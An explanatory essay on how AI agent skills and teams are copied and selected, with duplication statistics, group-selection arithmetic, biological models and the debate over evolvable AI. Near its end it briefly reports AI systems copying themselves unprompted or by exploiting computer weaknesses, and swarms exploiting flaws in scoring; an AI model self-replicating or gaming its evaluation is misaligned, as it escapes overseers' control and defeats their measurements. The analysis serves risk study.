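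An agent skill, like the Skills in Tencent's Team Memory, is a written procedure for an agent, stored as a folder with an instruction file and sometimes scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 as an open specification, so any company's agents can use it. According to *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares its task with a short description of each skill, then decides whether to load the full instructions.

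Anthropic also publishes its own skills on GitHub. One of them, web-artifacts-builder, contains instructions for the agent to run a script that sets up a web project, edit the code, and run another script that packs everything into a single page. A customer installs the skill by copying its folder.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also reads instruction files. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a company can put its standards and security policy in one file that applies across the organization, and each project can add a file with its own commands and rules. The company-wide file makes the company's agents more alike, while the project files make them differ from project to project.

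Instruction files now also work across vendors. Claude Code's file is CLAUDE.md, while several other coding agents use AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026 in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. Many projects had already linked the two files, with CLAUDE.md deferring to AGENTS.md in 1,540 GitHub repositories (project folders) and AGENTS.md deferring to CLAUDE.md in 182. Agents from different vendors therefore often work from the same text.

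Marketplaces make skills easier to find. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) describes four of them. ClawHub serves one agent, OpenClaw, while SkillHub, SkillNet and SkillsMP offer skills for Claude, Codex, Gemini and others. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) uses data from a fifth, skills.sh, which had 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers in that data.

### How much public material is duplicated

Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Only 1,877,981 of the files were distinct, and the other 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies.

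Counting exact copies misses skills that people have copied and then edited. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, built a detector that compares the descriptions, instructions and code of two skills and estimates whether one is a variant of the other. They ran it on 137,470 skills from the SkillsMP marketplace. 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% had at least one exact or modified copy.

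| Material | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files on GitHub | Byte-for-byte copies | 50.5% |
| SkillsMP skills | Exact duplicates | 14.6% |
| SkillsMP skills | Skills with an exact or modified copy | 66.8% |
| Marketplace listings | Listings that share a name with another | 46.3% |
| Rules for the Cursor coding tool | Duplicated lines | 28.7% |

The 66.8% figure depends on how similar two skills must be to count as copies. Zhu and colleagues used the strictest threshold they tried, and about 98% of the pairs it flagged in their labelled tests were real copies. The loosest threshold would raise the share to 89.0%. Some accounts collect and republish other people's skills, but leaving out the ten largest accounts lowers the share only to 56.1%.

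Similar skills don't always have a common source. Two developers who ask the same model for a code-review skill may get nearly the same text. Zhu and colleagues also estimate that the 137,470 skills contain only 56,043 different ideas, but this estimate is less reliable. Their method puts two skills in one cluster if a chain of similar skills connects them, so the skills at the two ends of a chain may have little in common. The largest cluster has 61,651 members, 45% of the total.

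The 46.3% for shared names comes from *Agent Skills* (2026). It is the crudest of these measures because unrelated skills can have the same name. The figure for Cursor, a popular coding tool, comes from *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), which examined the instruction files of 401 open-source projects. Developers copied lines from the documentation of software they used, from similar projects, and from public template collections. They reused instructions about how the model should behave more than other kinds, and usually wrote their own project descriptions.

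Most projects can differ from one another even when a high share of all files are duplicates. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, found that 64.2% of repositories with skills had none in common with any other repository. Copies are concentrated in the rest. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) examined 16,244 software-engineering skills that developers kept in their own projects and matched only 2,462 (15%) to a skill in a public registry. Some of the others may have been copied from elsewhere, but skills that developers wrote themselves probably still account for most of the differences between projects.

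These figures describe only public files. Vendors install configurations for paying customers in private, so the rate of copying among those customers could be much higher or lower.

### Whether developers copy what works

Copying acts as selection between configurations only if better ones are copied more. Seddik reconstructed who copied from whom in 2.19 million dated cases of a repository acquiring a skill. If a developer added ten or more skill files at once and one earlier repository already held at least half of them, Seddik counted that repository as the source. This rule usually identifies the catalog through which skills spread, not their original author. Where an installer had recorded the true source, the rule matched it in only 26.7% of cases.

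Repositories copy whole catalogs far more often than single skills, and almost all copies come from a few repositories. Developers also tend to copy from sources that others have already copied. In Seddik's model of these choices, a source with twice as many past copies is about three times as likely to be chosen, other things being equal. A catalog can therefore keep an early lead without being better. GitHub stars, which users award to projects they like, are almost useless for predicting which repositories others copy.

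Copying a whole catalog also spreads the skills nobody wanted, just as the Spanish notes in the insurance example would reach ten new customers. Seddik flagged skills that can take risky actions, such as running bundled programs, and tested the effect of removing them at the source. Removing them from the 100 repositories that the model ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 most-starred repositories.

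Worse versions of a skill don't necessarily disappear. Among skills with the same name, Zhu and colleagues found that 67% had a more complete alternative, meaning one with at least as much text, code and instruction, and more of at least one of these. But a longer skill may not work better, so this is weak evidence that developers keep inferior versions.

### How closely copies follow the original

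Developers usually copy skills with little or no change. Of the 2,462 skills matched to a registry, 1,841 were nearly identical to the original when developers added them to a project. Fewer than half of the 2,462 were changed locally afterwards. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) identifies 46 recurring patterns of change in 1,126 adapted skills.

Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies adopt a later edit to their source. Old and new versions therefore stay in use side by side, which preserves some variation between teams. It also means that when a developer fixes a fault, the fix reaches few of the people affected.

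An agent with an exact copy of another agent's configuration may still behave differently. About a third of copies between agents' skill folders now go from one company's agent to another's, and some of these skills refer to tools that only Claude Code has. The agent may also decide not to load the skill. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, adding a private CLAUDE.local.md file to a project that relies on AGENTS.md stops Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md, and the developer gets no warning. Group heritability can therefore be well below 1 even when the files are identical.

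### What copying does to eight teams

Suppose a vendor runs eight teams for eight customers, and they score 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75 on the same measure. The mean is 57.5 and the variance is 131.25. Assume for now that the scores depend only on the configurations and that copies are exact.

| What the vendor does | Scores afterwards | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 to 75 | 57.5 | 131.25 |
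| Replaces the bottom four with copies of the top four | 60, 65, 70 and 75, twice each | 67.5 | 31.25 |
| Copies the best to all eight customers | 75 for every team | 75 | 0 |

Copying the best configuration to every team raises the mean by 17.5 points at once, but leaves the vendor with no variation to select from. Replacing only the bottom four raises the mean by 10 points and keeps about a quarter of the variance. A second round of replacement brings the mean to 72.5 and the variance to 6.25, and a third brings every team to 75.

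Both methods eventually leave the vendor with one configuration. If the scores were accurate, nothing else changed and no new configurations appeared, the vendor would lose nothing by copying the best one immediately. Keeping some variation is useful when one of these conditions fails. For example, the provider may retire the base model, and the configuration that was best on the old model may be mediocre on the new one. A vendor with only one configuration then has no alternative.

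Copying doesn't reduce variation straight away if the vendor adds customers, as it might in a fast-growing market, and leaves its existing teams in place. With eight new customers on the best configuration, the variance across all sixteen teams rises to 142, because the new teams are all at the top of the range. The variance falls below its original value with the eleventh copy, and with 72 copies it is 41.

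The gain depends on copying the right configuration. If customers choose the most common one, as developers seem to do with catalogs, they might all end up with the one that scores 55. The variance would still fall to zero, but the mean would drop by 2.5 points.

### Why part of a score belongs to the customer

Part of a team's score may be due to its customer, as with the variants that vendors adapt to each client. Suppose that half of each team's distance from the mean comes from its configuration and half from its customer. For the team that scores 75, the configuration then adds 8.75 points to the mean and the customer adds another 8.75. Copying that configuration to everyone raises the mean by only 8.75 points, to 66.25. Replacing the bottom four configurations with copies of the top four raises it by 5, to 62.5. Both gains are half as large as before, because group heritability is 0.5.

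After the vendor copies the best configuration to everyone, the scores still range from 57.5 to 75, because the customers still differ. A manager who responds to this range with another round of copying would achieve nothing, because every team already has the same configuration.

The share of a team's above-average points that comes from its configuration rather than its customer probably also differs between teams. Suppose the team with 75 owes 5 of its 17.5 points above average to its configuration, and the team with 70 owes 10 of its 12.5. If configurations and customers each add zero points on average, copying the top scorer's configuration to every customer gives a mean of 62.5. Copying the runner-up's would have given 67.5, but the vendor has just removed it. If the vendor had replaced only the bottom four, each of these two configurations would now run for two customers. If the two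 new customers were equally difficult, the runner-up's configuration would score five points higher on its new customer than the top scorer's would on its own, and the vendor could correct its mistake.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark that tested skills in real software projects. The gains were limited, and some skills made results worse because they conflicted with the project they were added to. This suggests that a skill that helped its author can fail for the next user even if it is copied exactly.

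### Cloning one team or assembling parts from many

A new team can also come from several old ones. In a 1978 model of group selection, the population geneticists Montgomery Slatkin and Michael Wade distinguished two ways that new groups form. In the propagule pool, a new group's founders all come from one existing group, while in the migrant pool they come from a mixture of all the groups. A vendor that clones a whole team follows the propagule pool, and one that takes an agent from each of several teams is closer to the migrant pool.

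The propagule pool preserves more variance between teams than mixing agents from different teams does. If the four surviving teams in the example, with scores of 60, 65, 70 and 75, each consist of four identical agents, cloning each team once gives four new teams whose scores have a variance of 31.25. If the vendor instead fills each place in a new team with an agent from a randomly chosen surviving team, and a team's score is the average quality of its agents, the expected mean is still 67.5, but the variance between new teams falls to 31.25 ÷ 4, or about 7.8. With teams of ten it would be about 3.1.

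The agents vary as much as before, but three quarters of that variation is now within teams, as it is whenever a company randomly assigns agents to teams of four. Mixing therefore leaves less variation between teams for selection to act on and restores competition within teams.

Mixing can also break up good combinations. Suppose two teams both score 75, one with agents that send results as tables to an orchestrator that reads tables, and the other with agents and an orchestrator that use prose. Combining one team's orchestrator with the other's agents gives a score of 40. If the vendor picks the orchestrator and the agents separately at random, half of the new teams are mismatched and the average score is 57.5, whereas clones of either team would all score 75. The mixed robot teams of Waibel and colleagues had the same problem, because the program chose a separate parent for each member.

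However, cloning can't produce anything better than the best existing team. If one team has an unusually good orchestrator and another has unusually good tools that work with it, only a team that combines parts from both will have the two together. This is why the coding agents that shared experience improved faster. A vendor could mix parts to find better teams, then clone the best ones without changing them.

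Public skills fall somewhere between the two pools. Developers usually take many skills from one catalog, so those skills stay together, as in the propagule pool. But a catalog is only part of a configuration. The project that receives it already has its own model, instructions and local skills, and may later add skills from other catalogs.

### Why companies don't copy themselves

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why the best-run companies haven't cloned themselves and taken over every industry. Companies differ a great deal in efficiency, and many fail, so both variation and selection are present. Branwen argues that companies can't replicate, because they are made of people and a new division or spin-off may be nothing like its parent.

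In the eight-team example, this means a heritability close to zero. If the vendor tries to copy the best team to every customer but the copies inherit none of its advantage, the new teams score anywhere from 40 to 75. On average, the mean stays at 57.5 and the variance at about 131. Branwen likewise observes that large gaps in efficiency between companies persist, and that the average company seems little more efficient than one of 50 years ago, apart from gains due to new technology.

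Branwen relies on a general impression of the business world and does not measure how closely new companies resemble their parents. Some organizations, such as restaurant chains, do copy well. A chain can open a new branch with the same menu, layout and procedures as the old ones, so heritability probably varies a lot with how much of the work the company has written down.

Branwen also points out that bankruptcy is a very crude signal, because a company makes millions of decisions and its failure doesn't show which of them were wrong. A team's score has the same limitation, since a score of 75 doesn't show whether the prompt, the tools or the memory was responsible for it. Cloning the whole team avoids the problem because the clone includes whatever worked, but a vendor that assembles teams from parts has to know which parts to take.

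### Companies made entirely of AI

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, accepts Branwen's explanation but argues that it won't apply to future companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. Such a company could copy its best engineer, its chief executive or a whole team, along with all their knowledge. Patel expects companies to replicate "whatever collection of talent has proven most effective". The essay is about AI that can do basically any job a person can, and Patel is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such companies will work.

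In the example, Patel's companies have a heritability near 1, so they can take every team to 75 in one step. But the essay also describes a central AI that absorbs what all the copies have learned and passes it on to them, so teams inside such a company would soon be identical. The company could still improve without selection between teams, because each copy might discover something useful that the others then receive. This would be shared learning, as among the coding agents that pooled their records.

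Selection could still act between departments and between companies. Patel suggests that a company might give more money and computing power to departments that perform well, which would work only if the company kept its departments different. Patel also expects markets to keep selecting between companies, with each protecting its data and knowledge from rivals. Those secrets would preserve variation between companies because competitors couldn't copy them. If one company took over the whole economy, which Patel considers possible but not inevitable, no variation between companies would remain, just as none remains between the eight customers who all have the best configuration.

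### Copied minds that vary on purpose

Copying the best configuration to every customer doesn't have to end selection if something creates new differences afterwards. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to create them with emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain. An owner could train thousands of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest.

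For the eight teams, this would mean copying the best configuration to all of them and then changing each copy in a different way. If the changes spread the scores as widely as before, from 17.5 points below the parent to 17.5 above it, the next round would add another 17.5 points. The spread would probably shrink as improvements became harder to find. Shulman expects most changes to an emulation's software to do harm, and thinks the method is practical only because owners can easily delete the failures.

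Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Emulations that accept deletion would be more productive than those that resist it, because their owner could always replace them with a copy saved at its peak. As owners made more copies, wages would fall towards the cost of the computers, and a lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid the others for computing power.

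In this account, selection between groups continues for two reasons, whereas the eight-team example runs out of variation. First, regularly replacing copies with the same saved version stops them from drifting apart, so a lineage passes on its traits accurately. Second, some training methods would work only on the emulation they were developed for, so rivals couldn't adopt them and the lineages would stay different. Scaffolds that depend on one model protect a vendor's advantage in a similar way, at least until the provider withdraws the model.

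The comparison with emulations is loose, since language-model agents don't copy any particular person. But companies already start agents from the same saved weights and discard them when the task is done, without having to persuade them to accept this. The abstract of Shulman's January 2010 talk, Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), also applies the argument to intelligent software in general.

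Shulman thought a government could fill its army and police with copies that all had the same stable values, which might lead to a permanent dictatorship. He also thought the same reliability could let rival powers enforce treaties and avoid the dangers of unrestrained competition.

### Selection among companies in equations

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives a mathematical account of selection among companies that use AI. One of its equations is a Price equation with a term for selection between groups and separate terms for selection among the people and among the AI agents inside them. Another describes how a set of rules, such as a system of penalties for uncooperative agents, spreads from company to company:

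$$\dot{r}_j = r_j\,(V_j - \bar{V})$$

Here r<sub>j</sub> is the share of companies that use rule set j, V<sub>j</sub> is those companies' performance minus the cost of running the rules, and V̄ is the average of V over all companies. Rule sets that do better than average become more common, and the others become rarer.

This is much more gradual than what the vendor did with the eight teams. If each configuration's share grows in proportion to its score, one round raises the mean from 57.5 to 59.8 and lowers the variance only from 131.25 to 126.0. After many rounds, though, only the configuration that scores 75 would remain, because nothing in the equation creates new ones. Counting costs can change which configuration spreads. For example, if the one that scores 75 costs the equivalent of 12 points to run and the one that scores 70 costs 2, the second will displace the first. This could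 matter for agent teams, since orchestrators differ more in cost than in success.

Harré's equations in effect set heritability to 1, which leaves out the part of the problem that Branwen emphasizes. They omit the last term of the standard Price equation, which accounts for imperfect copying, and the equation for rule sets treats a rule set as equally good in every company that adopts it. If configuration accounts for only half of each difference, the first round gains 1.1 points instead of 2.3.

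Harré's case studies don't fill this gap. In one, Amazon's scheduling software gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which led to absences, accidents and protests, and the company eventually abandoned it. Because this case involves a company dropping a bad rule, it doesn't show how well a good rule works when another company copies it. Vendors of agent teams could measure this directly by recording how each configuration scores at the customer it came from and at the next few customers who receive it.

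## Selection imposed from outside by vendors and developers

Agent teams don't copy themselves. A vendor installs each new team, and a customer decides whether to keep it. The origin of animals and plants is a similar case. The first clumps of cells couldn't reproduce as clumps, and selection among clumps can't explain how they gained that ability, because selection only works on things that already reproduce. One answer is that their surroundings gave them a way to reproduce.

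### Cells in separate patches

In 2020 Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey published a model of this idea, ecological scaffolding. The environment has 64 patches, each with the same amount of resources. One cell lands in each patch and multiplies until the resources run out, and then the population dies away. After a fixed interval T, an outside event such as wind or a tide carries off 64 cells at random from all the survivors, and each founds a new patch with fresh resources. Cells can't move between patches at any other time.

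With x cells and y units of resources left out of an original N, growth inside a patch follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta x\,\frac{y}{N} - x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\beta x\,\frac{y}{N}$$

Here β is the rate at which a cell divides when resources are plentiful, and time runs in units of a cell's average life. The population peaks when βy/N falls to 1, because births then only just replace deaths. Solving the equations for one founder and a stock of a million units gives roughly these numbers of living cells:

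| Founder's growth rate β | After 10 units of time | After 30 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 55 | 45,000 |
| 1.8 | 3,000 | 300 |

In a patch that held both types, the faster cells would always crowd out the slower ones. When the types are in separate patches, the result depends on when the cells disperse. After 10 units of time, the fast type has far more cells to send out. After 30 units, it has long since exhausted its patch, while the slow type is near its peak.

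The simulations began with a growth rate of 1.8 in every patch and ran for 200 rounds of dispersal, with small mutations in growth rate. When the growing time before dispersal (T) was 10, the rate rose to 2, the highest the model allowed. When T was 30, the rate fell until patches peaked at about the time of dispersal, and groups left more and more survivors even though their cells grew more slowly. When T varied from patch to patch, the rate fell more slowly and not as far.

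In a second version, some cells were sterile. They used resources and left no offspring, but they made other cells from their patch more likely to disperse. With T at 30, cells evolved to produce a sterile cell in about 15% of divisions, but with T at 10, sterile cells disappeared.

In this model, the environment supplies Lewontin's three conditions for the patches. Gaps between patches keep the groups distinct, dispersal gives them offspring, and a single founder makes each new group resemble the one it came from.

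### When the outside structure goes away

Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, sorts groups by what gives them variation, differences in fitness and heredity.

| Bourrat's term | Source of the three conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Darwinian | An observer's way of drawing the groups | Clarke's list of tall giraffes |
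| Darwinian-like | Mechanisms in the surroundings | Cells in separate patches |
| Darwinian | Mechanisms inside the group, which let it withstand some changes around it | A multicellular animal |

If cells could move freely between the patches of the 2020 model, fast growers would invade every patch and the groups would dissolve. Bourrat therefore regards ecological scaffolding as the start of a transition. The transition is complete only when the groups keep their properties without the outside structure, a step he calls endogenization.

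His 2022 model shows one way this could happen. Cells live on a grid of 200 patches, and each inherits a growth rate between 0 and 2. Slow growers are also sticky, as they would be if they spent energy making glue, so they tend to stay put and keep out cells from other patches. A patch's cells all die if they become too numerous or if its resources get too old. Every T generations, a patch that contains very slow growers can send out a single cell to found a new group.

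Without an ecological scaffold, cells could also move to neighbouring patches in every other generation, and their growth rate rose to nearly 2 in all settings. When Bourrat banned that movement, the rate fell below 0.3 in most settings. He then ran the simulation for 30,000 generations with the ban in place for only the first 1,500. If patches held few cells and T was short, the growth rate stayed below 0.5 to the end. With larger patches and a longer T, it rose again, though in some settings the run ended before it had fully recovered.

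Some groups lasted because small steps back toward faster growth were harmful. A slightly faster cell gains a little by moving more often, but its descendants exhaust their patch before they can found a new group. Very fast cells would have taken over, but each mutation changed the growth rate by only 1% of the maximum.

The test is less demanding than it sounds because lifting the ban removed only one outside support, and the periodic chance to send out a founder continued. The model also assumes that slow growers can found groups in this way. Bourrat calls the results preliminary. Some experimental evidence also supports the process. Rainey and colleagues grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in separate glass vessels, where a lineage survived only by alternating between a mat and a dispersing phase. After ten cycles, the most successful lineage had evolved a genetic switch that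 made the change between phases fairly reliable.

### Customer sites as patches

Vendors impose a similar structure on agent teams.

| In the model | In deployment |
|---|---|
| A patch | One customer's site, with its own data and memory |
| Cells | Whatever can gain ground there, such as agents, notes or procedures |
| Growth in a patch | The orchestrator gives some agents more of the work, and some notes crowd out others |
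| Dispersal | The vendor copies a team to another customer |
| The interval T | The time between installing a team and copying it |
| A founder | The part of the team that the vendor copies |

The match is good because customers' data rules keep the sites apart and teams get their offspring entirely from outside, but the founders match poorly.

In a team of ten agents with separate memories, nine might handle duplicate invoices by method A and one by method B. If a vendor starts each new team by copying one randomly chosen agent ten times, on average nine in ten new teams will use only A and one in ten will use only B. Counting A as 1 and B as 0, the variance between the new teams is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the variance within each team is zero. Starting each team from two randomly chosen agents would halve the variance between teams. If the vendor instead copies the whole team exactly, every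 new team has the same nine-to-one split, so the variance between teams is zero.

An exact copy passes on differences that already exist between teams but creates none. New differences have to arise at the customers' sites, through tailoring or through what the agents record as they work, and they pass to later teams only if the vendor copies the changed team. If the vendor instead installs every team from the same master template, its teams may still come to differ, and customers may keep some and drop others, but whatever a team has learned is lost when its contract ends.

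How long a vendor waits between copies affects which team deserves copying only if a team's way of working can hurt its later performance, much as fast-growing cells wear out their sites. For example, a support team might close tickets quickly by leaving poor notes. It would look best after a month, but after a year the notes might slow it down enough for a more careful team to overtake it. A vendor that copies its best team monthly would then spread the careless habit, and one that waits a year would spread the careful one. Without some delayed harm of this kind, waiting longer only gives the vendor a better measurement of the teams.

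Unlike the wind in the model, vendors can also send the same update to every site at once, which removes differences between teams at any point in the cycle.

If a vendor stopped copying its teams, they would keep working until their contracts ended and leave no descendants. In Bourrat's terms, they are therefore at most Darwinian-like. Clarke's more lenient account might accept stable mechanisms in the teams' surroundings, but a vendor's installation procedure may not be stable, since a single manager can change it.

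### Breeding whole microbial communities

Biologists have long tried to breed whole microbial communities, for instance to break down waste. They grow several communities, choose the one that does the job best, and use it to start the next set. The results have often been unimpressive. In *The success of artificial selection for collective composition*, Lee, Shou and Park simulated the procedure to find out when it can work.

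Each simulated community contained slow-growing and fast-growing cells, and the aim was a particular mix of the two. Such mixes matter in practice because making a useful product often slows a cell's growth, and a mutation that breaks the production pathway speeds it up. In the simulation, fast cells grew about 6% faster, and slow cells occasionally mutated into fast ones. Each cycle began with ten newborn communities of 1,000 cells, which grew about elevenfold. The program then picked the community whose share of fast cells was closest to the target and founded ten new ones from it, each with 1,000 randomly drawn cells.

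The program reached a target of 90% fast cells from any starting mix. It never reached a target of 50%, and the communities settled at around 70% instead. It reached a target of 10% only if the first communities already had few fast cells. If they began with 45%, they also ended up near 70%.

Two opposing changes explain this. While a community grows, its share of fast cells rises. When the program then chooses the community with the fewest fast cells, the share falls again. A rough calculation with the researchers' settings, ignoring mutation, gives the size of each change in percentage points:

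| Share of fast cells in the chosen parent | Rise during growth | Fall from choosing the lowest of ten | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | +0.4 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.5 |

Competition within a community changes its mix most when both types are common, and there it outweighs selection between communities. Lee and colleagues compare this to a waterfall, where a raft can stay in the upper or lower pool but can't stop partway down or climb back up.

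Smaller newborn communities helped because drawing fewer cells makes the ten newborns differ more from one another, so the lowest of them is further below the average. With 700 cells or fewer, the program could reach any target. Adding more communities helped only slightly, and letting them grow longer made things worse.

Heredity matters here because a community does its job only while it has the right mix. Growth pushes the mix of every community in the same direction, so offspring consistently differ from the parent that the program chose. Random sampling also makes offspring differ from their parent, but in different directions, which gives the program variation to select from. In earlier simulations by other researchers, when cells used up a shared resource during growth, the two types evolved to compete in a way that returned the mix to its target. This resembles endogenization, because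 the communities restored their own composition and the program had less to correct.

A vendor can reproduce a mix of agents more easily than a microbiologist can reproduce a mix of microbes, because it can write the mix into a configuration file and copy the file exactly. It can also save a good team's state when the team is performing best. Changes that build up within teams as they run can therefore degrade only what the vendor copies from a running system. Suppose quick, sloppy notes accumulate in every team's memory faster than careful ones, and the vendor copies the best memory into new teams once a year. Each new team then starts with a worse memory than its parent started with, unless the teams differ enough that choosing the best one makes up for the decline.

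Lee and colleagues also found that founding new communities from the single best one worked better than using the top 5%. They point out that this result depends on leaving out differences that offspring don't inherit. An earlier study that included such differences found the opposite, because the top-scoring community may owe its score to them. A vendor likewise risks copying the wrong configuration when each score partly reflects the customer.

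### Breeders, ecosystems and domesticated AI

In 2026 a dispute began over how far evolution by human choice resembles evolution in nature. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. They separate two kinds of scenario. In breeder scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. A vendor does this when it copies its best team of agents to new customers. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in open environments that nobody controls.

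The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees with the distinction but thinks the danger is further off. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development resembles the domestication of animals. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he writes that domestic animals differ from feral ones because people control their reproduction. Dog breeders select against aggression towards people, so most dogs are gentle. Likewise, people who choose among AI systems could favour obedience, even in a ruthless market. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry adds that selection alone doesn't make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

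In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry uses the term "domesticated evolution" for the methods developers use to improve prompts and models through repeated variation and selection, because people define the benchmarks and decide what to copy at each stage. The coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds fit this description, since researchers set the rules for choosing which agents become parents of new versions.

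Neither side denies that breeding is a form of selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that domestication meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they consider it a less typical case the more foresight directs it. They disagree with Müller and colleagues mostly about which traits will spread and how long people will stay in control.

### Units of selection or selected products

Teams of AI agents can be units of selection even when people choose which teams to copy. The Price equation has no term for who does the choosing, so if the teams meet Lewontin's three conditions, the average team changes just as it would if a natural process had done the copying.

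An important difference from dog breeding is that a vendor both chooses which team to copy and builds the copy. A breeder decides which dogs mate, but the dogs produce the puppies themselves, and dogs that escape go on having litters. Because vendors build the copies, teams are closer to cars or software packages, which also spread when customers like them.

A vendor can use a successful team to improve its others by design or by selection. In design, the vendor's engineers find out why the team does well. They might discover that its reviewing agent asks for missing documents early, and write that step into every other configuration without copying the rest of the team. In selection on teams, the vendor installs the whole team elsewhere because its score was high, including parts that nobody has examined. Most vendors probably do some of both, and the more they copy without knowing why a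 team succeeded, the better the evolutionary description fits.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour in tests, which can miss rare and catastrophic failures. Suppose a team makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without one. If a vendor selects the team only for its test score and installs it for 500 customers with 1,000 tasks each, it will make about 50 such mistakes.

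Dogs mostly live with people who want gentle dogs, but a customer may renew a team of AI agents because replacing it would be expensive. A team that keeps its notes in a form no other system can read may therefore stay in use longer than a better team whose notes are easy to transfer. A vendor that copies whichever teams win the most renewals would then spread the unreadable format. People control every copy in this process, but a trait can still spread because it helps the team stay in use, even if nobody wants it for its own sake.

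Müller and colleagues also argue that human control may not last. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models did so by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They claim only that this ability could open the way to the ecosystem scenario, not that evolution produced it. A team would have more to copy than a single model, including its prompts, tools, memory and mix of agents, and the copies would have to inherit what made the team different. Most of the developers Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models. A team built on a closed model couldn't copy the weights, so its copies would need continued access to the provider's model, which the provider can cut off.

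Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" with measurable thresholds that would examine the whole agentic system as well as the model. For teams, a vendor could in principle record some of the relevant quantities, such as how much its teams differ, how closely copies resemble their originals, and what proportion of copies a person approved. The proportion approved would show how far a vendor had moved from breeding towards an ecosystem, whereas the two scenarios describe only the extremes.

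Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, raises the possibility that a tool and its user together become a new evolutionary individual. The paper argues that cultural practices can supply heritable differences in fitness at this higher level, as separate patches do for cells, if offspring inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect fitness. Children already resemble their parents, and an AI device could "reproduce" if someone copied its algorithms to the device of its user's child. A person and a device would then succeed or fail together and pass on the combination.

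Selection could act on an agent team and the company that uses it as a unit if the two were copied together. For example, if a company opened new branches and gave each a copy of its procedures and its agent team, successful combinations would spread whole. Most vendors instead take a team that did well at one customer and install it at another. Each copy separates the team from its first customer, so selection can't act on what the two achieved together.

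### Rival swarms in separate sandboxes

A developer could also set up the patches on purpose. One proposal is to run several rival swarms (large groups of agents with little central direction) in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, and amplify whichever does best. The sandboxes serve as patches, the length of the trial as T, and the amplification as dispersal.

How much the developer gains depends on the number of swarms, the spread of their scores and how much of a winner's lead its copies inherit. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain from copying the best is

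gain = heritability × k × standard deviation,

where k is about 0.56 for two swarms, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a heritability of 0.5, the gain is 2.8, 7.7 or 12.5 points. Going from two swarms to ten adds nearly five points for eight extra swarms, while the next five points take ninety more. This agrees with the finding of Lee and colleagues that extra communities helped only a little.

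Two swarms that start from the same configuration differ only by chance, like the fishing societies with identical settings. The developer would therefore have to copy what the winner recorded during the trial as well as its configuration, or start the rivals from different prompts, tools or models.

A developer can amplify a winning swarm in two ways. One is to shut down the losing swarm and double the winner from 100 agents to 200. This increases the number of agents with the winner's traits but leaves only one swarm, with nothing to compare it to in the next trial. The other is to found two new swarms of 100 from the winner, which lets selection continue. If the developer starts each new swarm from a few of the winner's agents, the two will differ, as patches with single founders do, but they may lose a good combination of agents. Saving a complete copy of the winner first removes most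 of that risk, because the developer can go back to it if both new swarms do worse.

The sandboxes have to stay closed to each other during the trial, or the swarms will copy each other's methods and the scores will converge. Sandboxes also limit what the developer can learn, because a swarm that exploits a flaw in the scoring will beat one that does the work properly, and copying the winner will spread the exploit. The developer can guard against this by first testing the winner on new tasks with a different scoring method.
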